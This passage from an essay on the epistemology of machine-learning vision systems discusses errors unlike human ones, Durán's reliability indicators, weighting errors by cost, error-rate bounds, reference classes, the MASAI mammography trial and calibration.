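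Choosing δ is also hard. Researchers usually measure distance on a tree of labels, where a husky and a beagle meet at "dog" but a husky and a motorcycle meet only near the root. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) uses such a tree to treat mistaking a Labrador for a golden retriever as much milder than mistaking it for a snake. But *Hier-COS* (2025) notes that common severity scores of this kind are hard to interpret and to compare between trees. Two steps might include every dog in one tree and every animal in another, so the same δ could be strict for one hospital's software and lax for another's.

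The other objection is that the limit would exclude accurate but strange systems and leave less accurate ones in use. Older research gives it some support. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) describes an earlier method that made mistakes less severe on average but also more frequent. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found that the lower average could mislead. Suppose a classifier makes ten mistakes with a severity of 10 each. If retraining adds ten mistakes with a severity of 2, the average falls from 10 to 6, although all the severe mistakes remain and the total has doubled. Karthik and colleagues compared several methods on two large image collections and found that they had mostly added mild mistakes instead of removing severe ones.

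Newer methods do better, including one from *When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026), which changes the training penalty to take the tree into account. For a picture of a husky, the usual penalty is the same whether the misplaced confidence goes to "beagle" or to "motorcycle". In the new method, the network has an output for every category in the tree, and a broad category's score includes the scores of everything below it. The target also covers several levels. With one typical setting and a three-level tree, the target for a husky is 0.6 for "husky", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.16 for the root. Confidence in "beagle" therefore counts towards "dog", unlike confidence in "motorcycle".

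This raised accuracy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and image collection, and the average gain across all 18 was 4.66 percentage points. The three exceptions all involved the network ResNet-34, which lost at most 1.57 points. Chan and colleagues trained six versions with the new penalty for every four with the old one and reported the best of each, which slightly favours the new penalty. On photographs of aircraft, another network identified 59 of 70 aircraft families at least as accurately as before. Training a network to make milder mistakes therefore need not lower its accuracy. However, the limit requires that the network never call a husky a motorcycle, and this training doesn't guarantee that.

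A model can sometimes be made to commit fewer severe mistakes without retraining. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) changed only the written descriptions that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, compares with each image. With descriptions based on the label tree, CLIP made fewer highly severe mistakes than with rival methods on four of five image collections. On the fifth, it made slightly more than with one rival method.

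More accurate systems also tend to make fewer absurd errors. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, used a program to sort the mistakes of 962 models. It set aside errors with a recognisable excuse, such as a faulty label, a confusion between similar categories, an untypical example, or an object that often appears alongside the one named. They called the rest severe failures. The more accurate a model was, the smaller the share of its errors that were severe, so someone who picks the most accurate of these models will usually get the fewest absurd errors. But even at equal accuracy, models trained on more data made fewer severe errors. Some of the excused errors would also look absurd to a person, who would not report an object merely because it often appears in such scenes.

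Even the top-ranked models still made absurd errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), expert reviewers examined every remaining ImageNet mistake of two leading models and classed about 40% as major, meaning that most people would probably not have made them. A strict δ would have ruled out both models, and probably all their rivals.

### Durán's reply

Durán accepts that SIS-errors are a real challenge but thinks reliabilism can meet it. *Beyond transparency* sets out his own version, which develops the grounds for trust he listed with Formanek and now calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as accuracy and robustness. Others concern the science built into the algorithm, or the debate and testing through which scientists and the public come to accept it. When an SIS-error occurs, he wants to know which indicator has failed, and he distinguishes three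 ways this can happen.

An indicator may be inadequate, meaning that it supports reliability only under certain conditions. A face recognition program may meet every industry standard and still misidentify people wearing surgical masks, as many programs did during the COVID-19 pandemic. An indicator may also be incorrect. Durán cites a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with an accuracy of about 95%. That figure was the only evidence for the network's reliability, and no theory of crime connects a person's guilt to the shape of their mouth. Finally, an indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a program that estimates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn for shopping around for drugs. Her pets' prescriptions were in her name, and nobody had checked whether the program could distinguish them from her own.

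Durán also separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error is a freak event in an otherwise sound process. His talk slides, *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, give the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory. Such an error is epistemic bad luck, like a wrong guess by a student who generally understands the subject, and he thinks it shouldn't damage the algorithm's good standing. To recognise bad luck, he proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same SIS-error comes back, bad luck is very unlikely to explain both runs, so the error is systematic.

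This test works poorly for these systems. As Karthik and colleagues describe it, the usual classifier is a fixed function of the picture, so it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic between computers. The network that classified the altered panda as a gibbon would repeat that error every time, and a network that mistook a husky for a malamute would repeat its error too. By this test, nearly all of a classifier's errors are systematic, including the harmless ones, and only the occasional hardware fault can be excused.

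More importantly, engineers can't learn how many other inputs an error affects by reproducing it. Suppose Clear misses a woman carrying an umbrella at a crossing. The cause may be a peculiar arrangement of light and shadow that will never occur again, or Clear may miss everyone who carries an umbrella. Clear would miss her again in the same picture either way, so engineers can't tell which explanation is right by rerunning it.

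Durán requires only similar conditions, so engineers could run a better test by moving the camera slightly, using the next frame of the video, or putting an umbrella in someone else's hand. If the miss disappears after any small change, it is probably rare in ordinary traffic, though someone could still reproduce it on purpose. Engineers could also retrain the network from a different random starting point, which the slides list as a source of random error. But a car carries one trained network, which will repeat its error even if many retrained versions would avoid it. Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks of different designs often share errors, so agreement between networks doesn't show that an error is human-like or harmless.

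Some systems cannot be run again after they fail. About 37 seconds after the first Ariane 5 rocket took off in 1996, software from the older Ariane 4 tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit whole number. The value exceeded the limit of 32,767, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. A reviewer objected that such a disaster should not be excused as bad luck, and Durán agreed, treating it as a case of an incorrect indicator. The software's good record came partly from flights of the Ariane 4, which moved differently, so the failure is a doubtful example of a rare error in a stable record.

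For systematic errors, Durán proposes a different response to each of the three failures. If an indicator has become inadequate, users should suspend their judgement that the algorithm is reliable until the old conditions return or engineers adapt it. Users can rely on the face recognition program again when people take off their masks. If an indicator is incorrect, users may keep relying on it only while no better indicator is available to overturn their belief. Theories of crime from sociology and psychology provide one for the program that was supposed to recognise criminals, so its users must revise their view. If an indicator is missing, the relevant community should debate the output and may override the earlier judgement. Kathryn's doctors, for example, could have compared the warning with her medical history. Durán would reserve such checks for critical cases, since checking every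 output would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

These responses work best once someone has found the cause. Until someone knows what triggers Clear's misses, engineers can't say when to suspend judgement, and they have no better indicator to replace the old one. That leaves only debate, with little evidence to inform it. Durán admits that his conditions will probably not cover every case, and he adds in his slides that it is unclear how much weight each indicator should have or what to do when two conflict. He also grants that ordinary errors can result from failed indicators, so the diagnosis doesn't explain what is special about absurd ones.

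Rathkopf and Heinrichs hope for a theory that would predict strange errors. HLRS's *The strangest error*, a short post on the website of the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, is more pessimistic. It argues that such a theory would have to solve the problem of induction, the puzzle of what justifies generalising from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that when one strange error is eliminated, another will develop. This may well be true of a theory that predicts every strange error. But engineers can find some patterns, such as ResNet-50's tendency to label noisy pictures "knife", without solving that problem, just as they can build bridges without solving it.

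In practice, Durán and Humphreys agree more than they seem to, since both think an error rate is not enough, but they differ on how to respond to a single SIS-error. Humphreys would withdraw the claim to reliability at once, while Durán would first look for the indicator that failed. Humphreys's rule seems too strict, because it would also disqualify any doctor who has made one dreadful mistake in a long career.

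The AI system BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, and the drug proved effective. It also makes patients more vulnerable to other viruses, which can be dangerous for people with weak immune systems, but Durán sees no reason to distrust the system as a whole because of this. It is debatable whether the system made an error, but the example shows that how serious an output is can depend on who acts on it.

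### Putting a price on severity

Reliabilists have a simpler answer to Humphreys, which is to count serious errors for more. Instead of an error rate, they can calculate an expected loss:

expected loss per case = sum over all kinds of error of (probability of that error × its cost)

If every error carries a loss of 1, the expected loss equals the error rate, which in the chemotherapy example is 0.05 for the oncologist and 0.01 for the AI. Now suppose that two of the AI's ten mistakes are disastrous and carry a loss of 100 each, while all other mistakes by the AI and the oncologist still carry a loss of 1.

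| | Errors in 1,000 cases | Total loss if each costs 1 | Total loss if two of the AI's cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI | 10 | 10 | 208 |

The AI's expected loss is now 0.208 per patient, four times the oncologist's, although it still makes a fifth as many mistakes. The ranking reverses when each of the two bad errors carries a loss above 21. Weighting errors this way takes account of Humphreys's point about severity while still counting them. It also explains why two rare errors can outweigh 990 correct answers in one setting and matter very little in another.

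The seriousness of an error depends on the harm it causes, and an absurd error is not necessarily more harmful than a plausible one. Suppose a car reads a 30 km/h speed limit sign as 80. The two signs look alike, and a tired driver might make the same mistake, but the car would speed up in a street where children may be playing, and its braking distance at 80 is about seven times as long as at 30. Suppose another car mistakes the sign for a balloon. No driver would do that, but if the car ignores balloons and follows the limit stored in its map, the error does no harm. If the car has no map and was already travelling at 80, the error is just as dangerous as misreading the number.

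Suppose the first car misreads 10 of 1,000 signs and each error does 50 units of harm, for a total of 500. The second car, which has a map, mistakes 30 of the 1,000 for balloons, and each error does 1 unit of harm, for a total of 30. The second car is much safer, even though it makes three times as many errors and they are ridiculous. A limit on how strange errors can be would probably reject it and approve the first car, because "80" is close to "30" on most scales of similarity and "balloon" is far from both.

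Engineers can build costs into the classifier as well as the evaluation. Karthik and colleagues revive an old method that picks the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the one with the highest probability. For each possible answer *k*, the program calculates

expected cost of *k* = sum over all labels *j* of C(*k*, *j*) × *p*(*j*)

where C(*k*, *j*) is the cost of answering *k* when the truth is *j*, and *p*(*j*) is the network's probability for *j*. Suppose a network gives "rose" 0.4, "bus" 0.3 and "car" 0.3. Confusing the two vehicles costs 1, and confusing either of them with a flower costs 2. The expected cost is then 1.2 for "rose" and 1.1 for "bus", so the program answers "bus", although "rose" is the most probable single label.

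The method does little about confident errors. Karthik and colleagues prove that when the penalties for errors are distances in a label tree, the method never changes the network's answer if that label has a probability above 0.5. So the network that was 99% confident in "gibbon" would still output "gibbon". On their two image collections, the mistakes in the method's top answers were only marginally less severe than those of an ordinary network.

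Penalties based on harm can do more, because mistaking a 30 sign for an 80 can carry a larger penalty than the reverse. Driving at 80 in a 30 zone might have a penalty of 100, and driving at 30 where 80 is allowed might have a penalty of 1. If a network gives "80" a probability of 0.9 and "30" a probability of 0.1, the expected penalty is 10 for driving at 80 and 0.9 for driving at 30, so the car could still treat the sign as a 30. But if the network gives "30" a probability of one in a million, the same penalties favour driving at 80. The penalties therefore protect people from an error only if the network gives the correct reading a high enough probability.

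A more basic problem is that the calculation covers only the kinds of error somebody has listed, so an error nobody thought of adds nothing to the expected loss until it happens. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for errors that are not strange, but they think we can know that a system is prone to strange errors without knowing what those errors will look like. Kathryn's case shows that the missing error can be mundane. Anyone who had thought of pets could have estimated how many patients have prescriptions for them and how much a false warning would harm those patients. No one had, so a careful estimate of NarxCare's expected loss would have left out that harm.

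The sum could include a term for unforeseen errors, but its size is hard to estimate. Suppose the AI in the chemotherapy example has an undiscovered flaw that affects one patient in 10,000 and causes a loss of 5,000 each time. That adds 0.5 to its expected loss per patient, ten times the oncologist's total of 0.05. Yet a test on 1,000 patients would have a 90% chance of including no such case, and the AI would then pass with its 990 correct answers. Oncologists make unforeseen errors too, but hospital routines already guard against many of their usual ones, so the unforeseen part is probably smaller. The claim that we already know what human errors are like is strongest here.

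An absurd error is a useful warning, even if it harms nobody, because it may be the first sign of a kind of failure missing from the list. When Clear first misses someone in good light, its engineers should look for similar scenes where it also fails, and estimate how common they are and how much harm each miss would do. Until they have done this, they don't know Clear's expected loss, even if they know its error rate is 1%.

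## What a measured error rate shows, and for which inputs

Reliabilists can believe Clear's reports without knowing why it sometimes misses people. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who set out reliabilism in 1979, used an espresso machine to explain why a reliable process is valuable, in a passage that Durán and Formanek quote. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but only a good machine is likely to make another good cup tomorrow.

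Durán treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, not just as a track record. An error rate is a track record, so its value depends on which new cases it helps predict performance on, and how well.

### Believing a machine that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, starts from the fact that computers can perform more steps than their users can check. Durán and Formanek call a process opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step behind its result. An expert in circuits could check a program that prints "hello world", but ResNet-50 performs roughly four billion multiplications to label one picture, and a person checking one per second would need about 127 years.

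Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the common response of making a system transparent by adding a second program to explain it only moves the problem to the second program. Suppose a program classifies skin cancers, and an explainer produces a heat map suggesting that the mole's shape and colour mattered most. Nobody can fully check the explainer either, and it may have left out whatever really mattered. A doctor would need independent grounds for thinking the explainer reliable, and if such grounds are enough to trust the explainer, the same kind of grounds should be enough to trust the classifier.

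This shows that explanations are not sufficient, but they can still be useful. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan mention models that diagnose diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. A heat map that highlighted the margin would be a good reason to suspect such a model, even if nobody could show that heat maps are reliable in general. Durán and Jongsma list transparency among the signs of reliability and even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

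Reliabilists also face a regress. Durán and Formanek expect researchers who rely on a testing method to have reasons for thinking it works, but they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán's three kinds of reliability indicator are technical performance, scientific practice and the social construction of reliability. People trust microscopes on all three grounds, because engineers build them using the laws of optics, trained observers use them, and other scientists can dispute what the observers report. The radiotherapy machine Therac-25, which gave patients overdoses of radiation, fell short on technical performance because its makers tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

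The program that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals shows why Durán wants more than a good score. Its makers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, retrained it on the same photographs with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell from about 95% to 48%. This sensible check suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it does not show that the difference had anything to do with crime. Any other systematic difference that the researchers had failed to control for would also have made accuracy fall when the labels were randomized.

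Grote and colleagues doubt that the other indicators can settle such matters. Expert judgement and past use are good evidence where experts agree on how to use a tool, but machine learning tends to disrupt that agreement. For example, judges disagree about how much weight to give a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Computational reliabilism might then presuppose the understanding it is supposed to provide.

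People can be justified in believing a prediction and still disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would respond to a raised risk by giving antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first. Researchers would have to track the babies' health to find out whether the program helps them.

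### A trial with 105,934 women

The strongest evidence of this kind for a vision system comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped the radiologists with detection. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

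The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round. This outcome avoids much of the difficulty of establishing ground truth, because nobody has to decide from an image whether a tumour is there. Some interval cancers are new tumours that no reader could have seen, but random assignment should make those about equally common in both groups.

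| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues planned the trial to test whether AI support was at most slightly worse, with up to 20% more interval cancers as the limit. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is just inside the limit. They do not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline, which rests on about 82 cases with AI support against 93 without.

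The higher sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, which fits the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI group therefore had nearly 80 more cancers detected at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would probably have found some of the extra tumours, and some might never have caused harm. The clearest benefit so far is that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, with no sign of harm to patients.

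This is a strong case for measured reliability. Researchers did not need to know whether the program's errors resembled a radiologist's to learn that women did about as well with it. But Gommers and colleagues tested a whole workflow, in which at least one radiologist read every scan. If the program gave a low score to a scan with a tumour obvious to radiologists, one of them could still catch it. The trial provides no error rate for the program on its own, and an equally accurate program might do worse in the same workflow if its mistakes were harder for radiologists to notice.

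AJMC, an American journal on managed care, lists further limits. The trial took place in one country, covered one round of screening, and did not record race or ethnicity. Less experienced radiologists might also get different results.

### Three divided by *n*

Interval cancers occur in almost two of every thousand women, so a trial of this size can measure them. Rarer failures need much larger tests. Suppose a detector fails on an unknown share *p* of images, and engineers test it on *n* images that they draw independently from the traffic it will meet. The chance that it gets every image right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence, engineers look for the failure rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

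(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 images without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a detector's error rate is about 1%. After 10,000, it is about 0.03%. To show that a detector fails on fewer than one image in a million, engineers need about three million images without a failure. If the detector fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7 / *n*, where *n* is the number of images, and they need about 4.7 million.

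The labels have to be nearly perfect too. If annotators mislabel one image in 10,000, three million images will contain 300 false labels, and a detector that was always right would appear to fail 300 times. Volkov and colleagues found that even ImageNet's validation labels fall far short of that standard. Engineers also can't save effort by filming. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces three million images in 28 hours, but 30 frames of the same pedestrian are hardly 30 independent trials.

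Grote and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only if engineers did not use the test images to choose the system. Suppose 20 detectors each have a true error rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 10,000 images, their measured error rates will vary by about 0.1 percentage points by chance, and the lowest will probably be about 0.8%. A company that chooses that detector and advertises its score will understate its true error rate. Error rates measured on a public test set can be too low for the same reason if researchers have used it for years to choose between designs.

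In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. In a passage quoted in Smith's *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), they start from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

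Even this is optimistic, because a car exactly as safe as the benchmark would cause three deaths on average over that distance and would pass the test only one time in 20. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, and would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale. Since some uncertainty will remain, they want regulations that can change with the technology. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier brings this conclusion into the current dispute over robotaxis. Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, but each software update raises the question of which earlier miles still count as evidence of safety.

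Injuries are more common than deaths, so a car's injury rate can be tested over fewer miles. Americans reported about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. But estimating deaths from injuries requires knowing the ratio between them. Human drivers had about 70 injuries for every death. A car that avoids nearly all minor collisions but occasionally fails to see a person at full speed could have far fewer injuries per death. Here the kind of error does matter to a reliabilist, because applying the human ratio to a machine is valid only if its failures resemble ours.

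Engineers can also reduce the miles needed by counting what they knew about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose that simulations and track tests make engineers 90% sure that their car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that a hidden flaw raises this to 5. A car with the flaw has an 8% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death, compared with 78% for a car without it. If no one dies in that distance, the probability of the flaw falls to about 1%.

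But if the flaw would raise the death rate only to 1.5, the same 50 million miles lower the probability of the flaw from 10% to 6%. Moderate amounts of driving can rule out a terrible car but not one somewhat worse than a human driver. The calculation also depends on the initial 90%, which has to come from indicators like Durán's. The same contribution warns that people still claim high levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence, and an overconfident starting figure would make this problem worse.

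### A good average and a bad subgroup

All of these bounds apply to the population from which engineers drew the sample. Suppose Clear's 10,000 pedestrians included 100 wheelchair users:

| | Tested | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 9,900 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The overall figure is correct, but it would dangerously mislead someone in a wheelchair. It would also change if the car drove in a place with a different mix of pedestrians. Near a rehabilitation hospital where one pedestrian in ten uses a wheelchair, Clear would miss 6.4% of people with the same software. Even if Clear had detected all 100 wheelchair users, the upper bound on its error rate for them would be 3%. That is a hundred times the upper bound for pedestrians as a whole if it had detected all 10,000.

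A reference class is the set of cases over which someone computes an error rate, and the reference class problem is that every case belongs to many such sets. A woman in a wheelchair and a yellow coat who crosses the road at noon is a pedestrian, a wheelchair user, a person in daylight and a person in yellow, and Clear may have a different error rate for each class. The class that combines all four fits her best, but the test may have included nobody in it. If the engineers keep narrowing the class until it fits her exactly, it will contain only her and they will have no data.

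MASAI's overall detection rate also doesn't hold for every group. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers overall but 71.1% in women with extremely dense breasts. The lower figure is the relevant one for women in that group, and it is still better than the 60% that standard reading achieved for them. The trial can't show whether the program works equally well across ethnic groups, because the researchers didn't record ethnicity.

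Durán concedes that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had a good reputation in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the best judgement of local doctors. A hospital in Copenhagen could not have relied on an American score, even allowing that agreement with doctors is not the same as being right and that some of the earlier praise was exaggerated.

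The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose argument Grote and colleagues summarise, argues for judging a vision system by its local reliability, meaning its reliability over a limited range of inputs around the actual case. Practically every vision system is unreliable over all possible inputs, because most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, which a classifier will still label. Even realistic pictures can produce errors. One network recognised a motor scooter with full confidence in its usual position but called it a parachute when the scooter was doing a wheelie. Yet people do seem to get justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use. Buijsman therefore limits the range by two conditions. The inputs must be similar to the actual one, allowing only plausible changes, and the answer must concern the same sort of thing. If the program reports a hammer, the relevant cases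 are those in which it reports a hammer or there really is one.

The range of inputs must not be too small, or any correct answer would count as reliable. Someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, so the method is perfect on a range containing only that problem. Buijsman therefore also requires that the success not be accidental, for instance because engineers trained the system on similar cases. His account gives sensible results for programs that judge gender from photographs of faces. One was about 99% accurate for white men and 65.3% for the group with the lowest accuracy, so a user could be justified in believing its answer about one face but not another. But the account depends on a measure of similarity, and Buijsman leaves open how large the range should be.

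Computer scientists have shown that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Suppose two programs estimate the probability of cancer on 10,000 scans, and both fit the data on every subgroup checked so far. But on 1,000 of the scans, program A's estimates average 30% and program B's average 10%. These 1,000 scans are a reference class, and the two programs can't both be right about it. If 12% of the women turn out to have cancer, A's estimates are 18 points too high on average. Engineers can lower them by that amount, which reduces A's mean squared error on these scans by 0.18², or 0.032. They then look for the next set of scans on which the programs disagree.

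Each correction reduces at least one program's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. With about 34,000 labelled cases, two fairly good programs will end up within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. So hospitals don't have to choose arbitrarily between two programs that seem equally good but give many patients different answers.

This procedure is useful for systems that see differently from people, because the disagreement between programs picks out the class of inputs and nobody has to think of it. But a failure that affects one image in a million can easily go unnoticed among the 5% of cases where the programs may still disagree. The procedure also can't detect a mistake that both programs make, and networks often share their errors.

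### Right, but easily wrong

Some philosophers think that even an excellent error rate over the right class of inputs is not enough for trust. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that a trustworthy source must be safe, meaning it could not easily have been wrong. He grants that generative AI, which writes text and describes pictures, is usually accurate, but denies that anyone can gain knowledge simply by trusting it.

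Pritchard gives the example of a lottery ticket with a one in 14 million chance of winning. If you conclude from the odds alone that your ticket has lost, you are almost certainly right, but Pritchard says you don't know it, since only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to win. If you read the result in a respected newspaper, you do know, even though newspapers probably misprint results more often than once in 14 million. Pritchard explains the difference by how little would have to change for you to be wrong, rather than by the error rate.

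He gives generative AI's descriptions of images as an example of such fragility. A system may describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, even though the two look identical to people. The research he cites is about ordinary classifiers that failed when a single pixel changed, so his argument, if it works, applies to them as well.

The lottery example seems to show that a low error rate and knowledge are different things, but it is less clear that people deciding whether to use a system need knowledge in this sense. Pritchard remarks that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds, but a reliabilist can explain why. If the jackpot is 7 million dollars, tearing up the ticket costs you 50 cents on average, and looking up the result is free. His other main example, a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails whenever someone pulls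 the cord, is weaker still. Nobody should jump with it, because one jump in 100 would be fatal. He thinks parachutes have a reserve so that failure could not easily happen, but an equally good reserve that fails independently also lowers the failure rate to one in 10,000.

Safety is similar to Buijsman's local reliability, since both depend on what the system does with inputs near the actual one. Buijsman requires the system to be right about most of these inputs, while Pritchard requires that no error be close by. How demanding Pritchard's requirement is depends on what counts as close. The panda image that a network classified as a gibbon differed only slightly in its pixels from an ordinary panda image, and if that makes the network unsafe, hardly any classifier is safe about anything. But the noise that caused the error had to be chosen very precisely, and a camera at a zoo will practically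 never produce it by accident. The same network can therefore be safe at a zoo but unsafe at a border crossing, where someone may want to fool the camera and the error could easily occur.

The requirement does not include human-like vision. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Vandenburgh that comes closer to demanding it. Under this proposal, a model yields knowledge only if it registers the right features and would also have been accurate in circumstances that did not arise. A system could meet the second condition using features no person would recognise, provided they are stable. A detector that found pedestrians by a regularity in their movement that people cannot see would be safe in Pritchard's sense if nothing likely to happen on a road disturbed that regularity, though this would be difficult to establish.

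Pritchard's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He objects to relying on AI as the only basis for a belief, but he accepts that people can gain knowledge with its help if they check its output. A radiologist who reads every scan provides that check, while a passenger asleep in a driverless car does not.

### Inputs that belong together for the machine

An average error rate is no less accurate when the errors are unlike a human's. Suppose some unknown pattern appears in one image out of 200 and always causes Clear to miss the pedestrian. A random sample of 10,000 images will contain about 50 of these, and the error rate will include those misses even if no one notices the pattern. The rate applies as long as the car stays in the traffic that engineers sampled.

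Engineers do need to know what the pattern is once the car goes somewhere else. If the pattern appears in one image out of 20 in a new city, it will cause misses on 5% of images there. Engineers can predict how Fog will do in that city by looking up how many foggy days it has. No weather service records how often Clear's pattern appears, and engineers can't count it themselves without knowing what it is.

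Engineers also cannot test every possible class in advance. Twenty yes-or-no properties, such as whether it is raining and whether the person carries a bag, already make more than a million combinations. Bounding the error rate at 1% for each combination would require 300 images without an error per combination, or about 315 million in all. Engineers therefore have to test the combinations that seem relevant to them. Their judgment would be a reasonable guide if the system had difficulty with the same things as people, but it can mislead them if the system does not. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, two of the cars never braked for pedestrians with reflective strips, whom anyone planning a night-time test would have counted among the easy cases.

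People are not always good at finding their own reference classes either. In the face-matching study, people's error rates depended heavily on their own ethnic group and that of the faces, which nobody could have learned from the photographs alone. But people have had a long time to discover such patterns in one another, and what they learn about one radiologist usually applies in part to the next. What engineers learn about one network may not hold for its successor, although networks of similar design do tend to fail on the same inputs.

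Testing a system again in each new place is often too slow to detect an increase in rare harms. A hospital outside Sweden might expect about 18 interval cancers among 10,000 women screened with its old method. If it adopted the MASAI workflow and interval cancers rose by 20% because the program suited its patients badly, there would be three or four extra cases. The number could easily vary by that much between groups of 10,000 women by chance, so the hospital could not tell from its own results that anything was wrong.

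## Whether confidence scores and abstention catch non-human errors

An error rate describes a whole class of inputs, but most vision systems also output a confidence score for each answer. If a system's confidence dropped whenever it made an absurd mistake, engineers could have it abstain and refer those inputs to a person, even without knowing what triggers the mistakes.

This works only if the confidence scores mean something. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of answers it gets right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compute it by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence:

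ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a system gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 85% of those right. It gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 70% of those right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.075.

### A hundred errors at night

Suppose a program labels 10,000 pictures of a road as containing a person or not, always with 99% confidence. If it gets 9,900 right and 100 wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But all 100 errors may be missed pedestrians at night. If 200 of the pictures are night scenes, the program is wrong on half of them while still reporting 99% confidence.

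A system can therefore be calibrated even if its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence scores distinguish successes from failures. They point out that accuracy alone can't distinguish an AI agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Adding perfect calibration doesn't help, because the road program's scores would look the same if its 100 errors were scattered at random.

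Multicalibration is a stricter requirement, under which confidence must match accuracy within many groups of inputs as well as overall. The road program fails it once "night scenes" is one of the groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a check that doesn't require naming the groups first. Engineers train a second program to predict, for each input, whether the first will be right. If its predictions are better than the first program's own confidence scores, those scores are misleading on some inputs. A second program that learned to react to dark pictures would expose the problem even if no engineer had thought of night. But it needs examples of the errors to learn from, and a failure that affects one picture in a million provides hardly any.

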